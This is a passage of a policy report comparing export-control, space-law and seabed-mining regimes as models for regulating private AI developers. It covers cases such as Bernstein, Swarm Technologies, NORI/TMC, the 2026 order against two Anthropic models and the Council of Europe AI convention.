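A buyer who knows the list can avoid its controls by ordering an item slightly less accurate than the entry describes. Iraq bought many unlisted goods for its weapons programmes in the 1980s, and the United States and other suppliers responded with catch-all controls. These require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the item is for a prohibited end use, such as a chemical weapons plant.

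Under American rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier that receives a large order from an unknown trading firm cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But the company has to make the first judgement, often with much less information than a government has, and two companies with the same facts may reach different conclusions.

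BIS officials can remove the doubt by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. Lawfare points out that this avoids the delay of publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its two most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. It followed them with a general rule that October.

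### Transfers by email and teaching

Export controls also cover intangible transfers, such as sending designs or software electronically or teaching a skill, because a foreign engineer with the right drawings may be able to build a machine without importing it. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

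John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data and took some of it on a trip to China. In 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison under the American law on military exports, which has similar rules on sharing restricted data with foreigners.

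Governments rely on company records, audits, informants and employers' fear of prosecution to control transfers by email, which customs officers cannot search as they would a container. These controls work best on organisations with lawyers and something to lose, and less well on individuals who share files privately.

### Why published information is exempt

Wassenaar's general notes exempt basic scientific research, as well as technology and software in the public domain, which anyone can obtain and share freely. Requiring a licence would be useless for information that a foreign buyer can read in a library, and science would slow down if researchers needed permission to discuss published results. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in the United States the exemption also protects the constitutional right to free speech.

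It is less clear whether the exemption also covers the act of publishing, and countries answer differently. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government said he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government was right to require it, because the results were not yet public and went beyond basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence, since he already had one.

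The United States generally lets people publish unclassified dual-use technology without seeking permission, and export controls no longer apply to the technology once it is published. An American researcher can therefore publish information worldwide even when emailing it privately to one person in China would require a licence.

### American encryption controls and the Bernstein case

Until 1996 the United States controlled most encryption software as a weapon. Companies could usually export only weak versions with 40-bit keys, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The controls also treated the same program differently on paper and on disk. It was legal to export the code for PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, as a printed book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a copy and turned it back into working software.

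Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge held that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech that the Constitution protects. President Bill Clinton then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but Bernstein still needed a licence to publish online and continued his case.

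In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges found that the rules let officials block publication in advance without clear standards, a firm deadline or adequate court review. They limited their decision to source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, and left open whether other software deserves the same protection.

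The ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, but the government then changed its rules and the rehearing did not take place. In April 2000, in a case brought by the Ohio law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court agreed that source code is speech. But it added that the government may regulate what the code does if the national security interest is strong enough.

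Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. A 1999 study counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. On 14 January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export most mass-market encryption of any strength after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code online after sending the government a copy or its web address. BIS has since dropped that notice requirement for standard encryption methods.

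### Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to control spyware. Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had sold tools for breaking into phones and computers to governments that used them against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's defences to extract or alter data, or to make a program run external instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, which would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone an exporter.

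Security researchers objected that the word "technology" covered much of their work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to show its maker how an attacker could exploit it, and under the 2013 entry, doing so could require a licence if the maker was in another country. A conversation between colleagues of different nationalities on one company's security team could also require one. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not resolve how Japan's version of the rule applied.

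BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. It withdrew the proposal, and the United States asked Wassenaar to reopen the text and brought security researchers to the negotiations. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control an intrusion. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and lets companies make many sales without a licence.

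The revision fixed the damage to defensive research, but a licence requirement only works against spyware if officials refuse sales to buyers likely to abuse it. Israel, which is not a member of Wassenaar but follows its lists, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to foreign governments. Some of those governments used it to spy on journalists and opposition politicians.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

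In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, put the weights of AI models on the American control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

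A company would have needed a licence to copy such weights to a server abroad or give them to many foreign employees. If they met security conditions, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners could move weights to most countries without a licence. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad using American chips.

BIS exempted open weights, however much computation had gone into training them, because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever a company anywhere published a stronger open model.

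The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The order against two Anthropic models

In an "is informed" letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, in any country. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

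Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that other public models could find the same flaws and that defenders use this ability every day. Researchers had made much the same objection to the entry on intrusion software. Anthropic said it supported government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

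The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a catch-all control on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that control to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

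Lawyers also doubted that access to a model is an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting someone use software remotely, without transferring the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

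The government's best argument for treating access as a transfer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. If that recovers much of what the weights contain, access is closer to a transfer than it looks. But Harvard Law Review compares this with American rules on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Another theory is that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helps someone build a listed item. That would better support controlling particular answers than banning the whole model.

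On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the order on Mythos, and a few days later he withdrew the order. According to DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks. The Commerce Department's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirmed that the two models no longer needed export licences. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

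The order, on the day it arrived, stopped a private developer from offering two models anywhere in the world. Parliaments have taken far longer to implement the weapons treaties. Officials did not define which capabilities they considered too dangerous, so other developers could not tell from the order what to avoid. The government could use the same method again but would face the same legal objections.

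### American controls in late 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has had a narrower rule on remote access, which regulates chips rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Because the licence is for the chips, BIS does not have to argue that renting time on a computer is an export.

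The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the 2025 rule. The 12-million-unit limit therefore restricts Chinese companies well before they could rent enough computing power at one site to train a model that large.

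BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that operate as one network, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence for the change. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

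Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to many countries, including China and Russia. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

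No entry on the American list now covers model weights. Catch-all controls can still apply to unpublished weights, for instance if a developer knows that the recipient will use them in a prohibited weapons programme. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips or cloud computing to train a model could require a licence if the provider knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country.

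Published weights are exempt from these controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at chokepoints. Chips are one chokepoint, because people still need hardware to run a downloaded model.

A new American law that required a licence to publish weights would revive the argument in Bernstein's case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The developer's claim would probably be weaker than Bernstein's, because he wrote source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training process produces weights that people can barely interpret. Congress could also avoid the procedural defects in the encryption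 rules by setting clear standards and a short deadline for decisions, and by allowing a quick appeal to a court.

### China's draft list of 23 technologies

China already controls some AI exports through a catalogue of technologies. CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has one part for banned exports and a much longer part for restricted ones. In August 2020 the government added speech recognition and personalised recommendations, and required permits for transferring them abroad, according to Taipei Times (2020). At the time, President Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Because that business depends on such a recommendation system, the new entries gave Beijing a say in the sale.

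On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

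| What the developer does | American rules, early December 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies unpublished weights to a server abroad | No licence unless a catch-all control applies | Licence if the technology is on the restricted list |
| Lets people abroad use a model on its own servers | No general control; the government imposed and withdrew one in June | Not covered |
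| Shares weights that are already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishes new weights | No licence | Simplified licensing if the technology is on the list |

The simplified licensing suggests that a Chinese company might need permission to release a model's weights for the first time, although the exemption would cover the same weights afterwards. Such a requirement would be closer to the Dutch position on Fouchier's paper than to the American one, and it would let Beijing stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model.

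Neither American nor Chinese export rules limit what a laboratory may build for use at home. A company in California or Hangzhou that trains a model able to copy itself needs no export licence if the model stays in the country and no foreigner receives it. The rules also protect each country's lead over the other, so a government may refuse to share a harmless model and approve the export of a dangerous one to an ally. Licensing could help enforce a red line on AI by stopping forbidden systems from crossing borders, but a separate law would have to prohibit building them.

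### Consensus rules, Russia and countries outside the regimes

The United States wrote its 2025 rule on model weights without waiting for a shared list to include them. Wassenaar could not have moved quickly, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has unilaterally blocked updates to the control lists. Russia would have obvious reasons to do so, because Western members have banned many exports to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members have no easy way to expel Russia, because even the rules of procedure depend on consensus.

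Governments can also adopt controls outside the group. In September 2024 the United States put controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The EU added similar items to its common list in 2025. This produces rules faster, but each government has to find its own legal basis, and the texts can differ, so an exporter may face a control in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

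Consensus also has an advantage, because once every member has agreed on a list entry, a company refused a licence in Germany is less likely to lose the sale to a rival in Japan. Members of the nuclear, chemical and missile groups also tell each other about refusals, and consult before approving essentially the same sale. Wassenaar's members report refusals too, but one member can approve a sale that another has turned down. A buyer seeking a dual-use AI system could therefore keep trying until a supplier's government agreed.

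China's absence from Wassenaar matters more for AI than Russia's veto, because Chinese companies build many of the strongest open-weight models. Even a unanimous decision by Wassenaar would not oblige China to control them. Other non-members matter because goods can pass through them, as the Khan network's did through Dubai. None of the five countries in the November rule belongs to Wassenaar, although Malaysia and Singapore have control lists based largely on the regimes' lists.

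The United States uses its position in the chip industry to reach companies in such places. Its controls cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need an American licence to sell to a customer in a third country. In the November rule, BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. Like the grey list for banks, this pressure works on countries that need what the stronger states control. It gives Washington much less influence over a developer that trains on Chinese chips and publishes its model from China.

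## Space and the deep seabed: treaties that make states answer for their companies

Under the law of outer space and the law of the deep seabed, a government that lets a private company operate can be held responsible by other states for the consequences. This is stricter than export control, where a government has usually not broken any promise to other countries when a company evades a licence.

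### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments. The United States refused because the telephone company AT&T had already paid NASA to launch a communications satellite. The compromise, which became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, lets companies operate in space on the condition that states answer for them.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. States must also ensure that these activities comply with the rest of the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (United Nations, 2002). A government must therefore regulate private spaceflight, and its duty continues after the launch.

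Article IV of the same treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which is close to a red line. If a company did so without its government's knowledge, the state would be in breach on the usual reading of Article VI, even though the general rules of attribution would not treat the company's act as the state's. Some lawyers read the words "for assuring" more narrowly, as a duty to supervise carefully, which would give a deceived government a defence. No international court has chosen between these readings.

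The Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State Party". A company may have its headquarters in one country, control its satellites from another and launch them from a third. Britain and the United States deal with this by licensing both launches from their own territory and launches by their nationals abroad.

### Who pays when a space object causes damage

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching states liable for the cost of accidents. A state is a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one rocket can have several launching states.

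Suppose part of a rocket destroys a house in Kenya. Kenya has to show where the object came from and what it damaged, but not that anyone was careless. It can claim the full cost from any one of the launching states, which can then ask the others to contribute. The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. A launching state can reduce or avoid its liability only by showing that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

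When one satellite hits another in orbit, however, the launching state pays only if the collision was its fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible", which can include a company.

| | Object damages property on Earth | Object damages a satellite in orbit | Seabed mining company causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that may have to pay | Any launching state | A launching state | The state that sponsors the company |
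| What the claimant must prove | The object caused the damage | Fault by the state or by someone it is responsible for | The state failed in its own duties, and this caused the damage |
| Whether careful regulation protects the state | No | Not if a company it is responsible for was at fault | Yes |

States present claims under the Liability Convention through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If another year of talks does not settle the claim, either side can require a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. The Convention covers death, injury, harm to health and damage to property. It does not cover the launching state's own nationals, who have to rely on domestic law.

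States have invoked the Convention only once, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Because the satellite belonged to a government, the case did not test what happens when a private company causes the damage.

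A government that could face an unlimited claim over a company's rocket has a strong reason to inspect it before launch and to make the company share the cost, although neither treaty mentions insurance. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 makes it a crime to launch or operate a space object without a licence, and operators must reimburse the government for claims against it. Since 1988 American law has required launch companies to insure themselves against third-party claims or show that they can pay them. The regulator sets the amount, up to $500 million, based on its estimate of the largest loss that is reasonably likely.

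### Swarm Technologies and its four satellites

Swarm Technologies, a start-up in Menlo Park, California, planned a network of about 100 tiny satellites to relay data from devices on the ground. The first four, called SpaceBEEs, were each a quarter the size of a single-unit cubesat, a cube 10 centimetres across. Swarm needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States. Gizmodo reports that the FCC thought the satellites were too small for the American tracking network to detect routinely. Other operators need tracking data to steer their satellites around them.

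In December 2017, the FCC dismissed Swarm's application for its SpaceBEE satellites. A month later, an Indian government rocket carried them into orbit from an island on India's coast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). Fortune (2018) describes Swarm as the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

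Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC discovered the launch, according to the agency's order, *Federal Communications Commission FCC 18-184*. The investigation also uncovered unauthorised radio tests, some with weather balloons. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan.

The United States was the obvious state to answer for Swarm under Article VI. Its regulator, the FCC, had refused permission, but Swarm went ahead without the authorisation that Article VI requires for private activity. The refusal was no defence on the usual reading of the article. It was a good defence on the narrower reading, although the FCC had not supervised Swarm closely enough to notice the launch beforehand.

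India was clearly a launching state, since its space agency launched the rocket from Indian territory. The United States was one only if a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys a place on a rocket, and the Convention does not settle that. The SpaceBEEs hit nothing, so nobody had to resolve the question. If one had hit a French satellite, France could have cited Swarm's defiance of the FCC as strong evidence of fault. But to recover money from the United States under the Convention, it would also have had to show that the United States was a launching state. Against India, it would have needed to prove fault by India or someone India was responsible for, perhaps because the space agency had not checked for an American licence. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* traces the underlying problem to the 1967 treaty, which does not explain how responsibility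 for companies relates to liability for launches.

The penalty probably did little to deter others. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly wrote that it was "probably not significant enough to deter" future violations (Via Satellite, 2019). Swarm raised $25 million from investors the month after the settlement, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. The FCC had a stronger sanction available, which was to refuse the further licences Swarm needed to sell its service in the United States. But even before the settlement, the agency had let Swarm launch three more satellites.

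A 2024 American presentation on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists only two later enforcement cases, against L3Harris in 2019 and DISH in 2023. That may mean most operators obey the rules, or that the FCC rarely catches those who don't. The FCC also warned the industry after the Swarm case that satellite licences are mandatory. Launch providers could prevent another unlicensed launch more reliably by refusing to load any satellite whose owner cannot produce a licence from its home country.

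### Sponsorship of seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority manages its minerals. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

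A government can choose whether to sponsor a deep seabed company, and by sponsoring one it deliberately accepts duties for that company. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives governments no such choice and makes them responsible for their companies' activities in space.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, agreed to sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), but then worried that one serious accident could cost more than it could pay. In 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority ask for legal advice from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The eleven judges replied unanimously on 1 February 2011.

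In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber explained that sponsorship exists because the convention binds only states, while mining companies are subject to domestic law. The sponsoring state must use its power over the company to "ensure" that the company complies with the convention, the Authority's rules and its contract. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee of compliance.

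The Chamber said that diligence requires a sponsoring state to pass laws and regulations and back them with administrative measures, which may include active supervision of the company. The state's environmental rules cannot be weaker than the Authority's. The state must keep its measures in force and up to date for as long as the company's contract lasts. It must generally do more when the company starts commercial mining than when it is only exploring, because mining is riskier.

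A private agreement between the government and the company is not enough to meet the sponsoring state's duty. Other states might never see the agreement, so they could not check whether the sponsor had complied, and only the company could enforce it against the government.

The sponsor also has duties that do not depend on the company's behaviour. It must assist the Authority, take precautions against plausible risks even when the science is incomplete, and make sure victims of pollution can seek compensation in its courts. Having laws to supervise the company does not excuse a sponsor that fails in one of these duties.

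### When the sponsor is liable and who bears the rest of the loss

Some participants in the 2011 proceedings argued that a sponsor should pay for damage its company causes even if the sponsor is not at fault, as a launching state must when its space object causes damage on Earth. The Chamber rejected this, holding that a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove that causal link. If a sponsor fails to supervise its company but the company causes no damage, the sponsor has still broken international law, but it owes no compensation under the convention's own liability rules.

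The company is liable for the full damage that its wrongful acts cause. If it goes bankrupt and its sponsoring state had taken reasonable measures, nobody has to pay for the remaining damage. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to fill it. Fifteen years later, JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reported that the Authority's members still had not settled the rules on liability and environmental compensation.

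The Chamber held that sponsoring states have the same general duties whether they are developed or developing, so Nauru's poverty would not entitle it to a lower standard. If the duties differed, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation. Those countries would become sponsoring states "of convenience", much like the flags of convenience under which many ships sail.

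The Chamber accepted that rich states may have to take stricter precautions, because the Authority's regulations tie precaution to each state's capabilities. The convention also helps poor states, for example by reserving some mining areas for them. Still, the Chamber's emphasis differs from that of the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, in which a state's resources affect how much it must do. The Chamber's stricter approach makes sense where a company can choose its regulator, though a small government may find it hard to supervise ships and machines thousands of kilometres away.

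### The Metals Company and the American route

NORI now belongs to The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm that also owns Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. NORI and TOML both have contracts to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. NORI signed its contract in July 2011, less than six months after the Chamber's opinion. But the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, so it has not allowed any company to start mining commercially.

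The United States is not a party to the convention. The American Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing, and TMC's American subsidiary applied within days. It asked to explore and mine many of the areas that TMC's subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

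The Authority's Council, its executive body, then asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI could have lost its exploration contract, which was due to expire in July 2026. NORI and TOML sued the Authority, alleging unfair procedure. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first disputes between opposing parties before the Chamber, which until then had only given advice.

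On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give NORI information about the procedure, but it did not suspend the inquiry (Hong 2026, *Before Exploitation Begins*). Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract. The commission had recommended five more years after concluding that NORI had tried in good faith to meet its obligations but that reasons beyond its control had kept it from finishing its preparations for mining (International Seabed Authority 2026). Many Council members said the extension should not affect the inquiry, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. For now, TMC can pursue both routes at once.

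The American application has moved forward too. NOAA certified the exploration part, and on 30 September two conservation groups sued over it, saying NOAA had withheld documents that the public was entitled to review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November TMC said it expected a decision on both the exploration licence and the commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of NOAA's review in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

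If TMC mines under an American permit, there may be no state that has to answer for it under the 2011 opinion. The United States never accepted the convention's duties. Many governments argue that the ban on mining without the Authority's approval has become customary law and binds everyone, but the United States disagrees. Canada is a party, and the convention requires parties to ensure compliance by companies that their nationals effectively control. But the Chamber interpreted this as a duty of sponsoring states, and no state sponsors TMC's American subsidiary.

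Nauru has a more direct problem. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, says that Nauru and NORI revised their sponsorship agreement in May 2025 in a way that anticipated mining under American permits. If so, the revision would be hard to reconcile with a sponsor's duty to assist the Authority. PINA (2026), a Pacific news service, reports that Nauru's government says its priority is to protect its role as a sponsoring state while keeping seabed rules fair and workable for small islands.

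Other parties could still make the American route less attractive by refusing to buy or process the metal, or by restraining their own companies from helping. Greenpeace wants governments to restrain Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company that has agreed to supply TMC's American subsidiary with mining equipment. At the July meeting, the Authority's members reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the Area and discussed asking the Chamber for another advisory opinion, on activities outside the convention (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Such an opinion would not bind the United States.

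### How far the model would suit AI

Both regimes supervise few companies. The Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Rockets launch from only a few dozen sites, and a launch is hard to hide, although the FCC overlooked four small satellites aboard one.

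The largest AI training runs are fairly similar to space launches. Few companies can afford them, and the data centres need enormous amounts of power and specialised chips. A government could license such a run in advance, as it licenses a launch, and require the company to carry insurance. But many more people can train smaller models or modify existing ones, and a state could not realistically authorise and continuously supervise them all.

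Deciding which state is responsible would also be harder. A satellite is a single object, and the state that registers it keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. A company might train a model in one country, while someone else modifies a copy in a second and uses it to cause harm in a third. A treaty could adapt the broad definition of a launching state and let victims claim from either the developer's home country or the country that hosted the training. Each country would then have a reason to check what the other had approved, which nobody did effectively for Swarm. The case for making either country pay would weaken as more people copied and altered the model.

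Proving what caused the damage could also be difficult. Canadian searchers recovered pieces of Cosmos 954, but investigators of a cyberattack may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, or whether they needed it. Many proposed red lines would also prohibit a system before it hurts anyone, when there is no damage to compensate and liability rules don't help. In those cases, the useful parts of space law are the state's duty to authorise and supervise and its responsibility for a breach.

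Governments would probably find the seabed standard easier to accept than absolute liability, because under it a state that regulates carefully is safe from claims. When governments accepted absolute liability for space in 1972, they ran nearly all launches, so they were mostly taking responsibility for their own rockets. Under an AI treaty with absolute liability, the United States and China would have to take responsibility for private companies from the start, and a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer, or perhaps any government, could pay.

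Both regimes are weakest when a company can get what it needs from another country. Swarm found a rocket in India, which is a party to the space treaties, and a routine check of Swarm's paperwork could have stopped the launch. TMC's case is harder because the company turned to a powerful government that rejects the Authority's rules and wants the minerals. A laboratory that could not find a sponsor for a forbidden AI system might move to a country outside the treaty, and unlike a mining company, it would not have to ship heavy cargo to its customers.

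## AI rules already in force: what they require of private developers

National and EU laws impose nearly all the rules that AI developers must already obey. The first treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, has not taken effect, and each government that joins can decide how far to apply it to companies.

### A treaty that lets governments choose how to treat companies

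The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Japan, Canada and Israel helped negotiate it, but China did not.

The convention takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. In late October, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government database Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but no second ratification. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the convention still needs at least four more ratifications,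 including at least three from member states. Even if four governments ratified it this month, it would not bind anyone until April 2027.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

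Three signatories have chosen how to address private actors under the convention. Norway will apply the convention's duties to them, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify any.

Those measures can be weak. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that a party may not need new legislation and can use administrative or voluntary measures, as long as the party does more than acknowledge the risks. Suppose Country A persuades its AI companies to sign a code of conduct. If one company ignores the code, prosecutors cannot charge it with an offence for doing so, and Country A has probably still met its obligation. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not allow this, because it requires criminal penalties.

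The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. But the compromise made it easier for governments that regulate companies differently to sign the same text.

The convention also has three exclusions:

- It does not cover national defence.
- A party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, even when a private company carries them out. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the civilian uses stay within the convention.
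- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a laboratory trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own servers, Country A could therefore argue that the convention did not require it to intervene.

The convention does not ban any AI system or use. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the party can still decide against a ban.

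Each party must have an independent national body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The convention does not provide for international inspectors or penalties. Governments that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute.

### The practices that EU law bans

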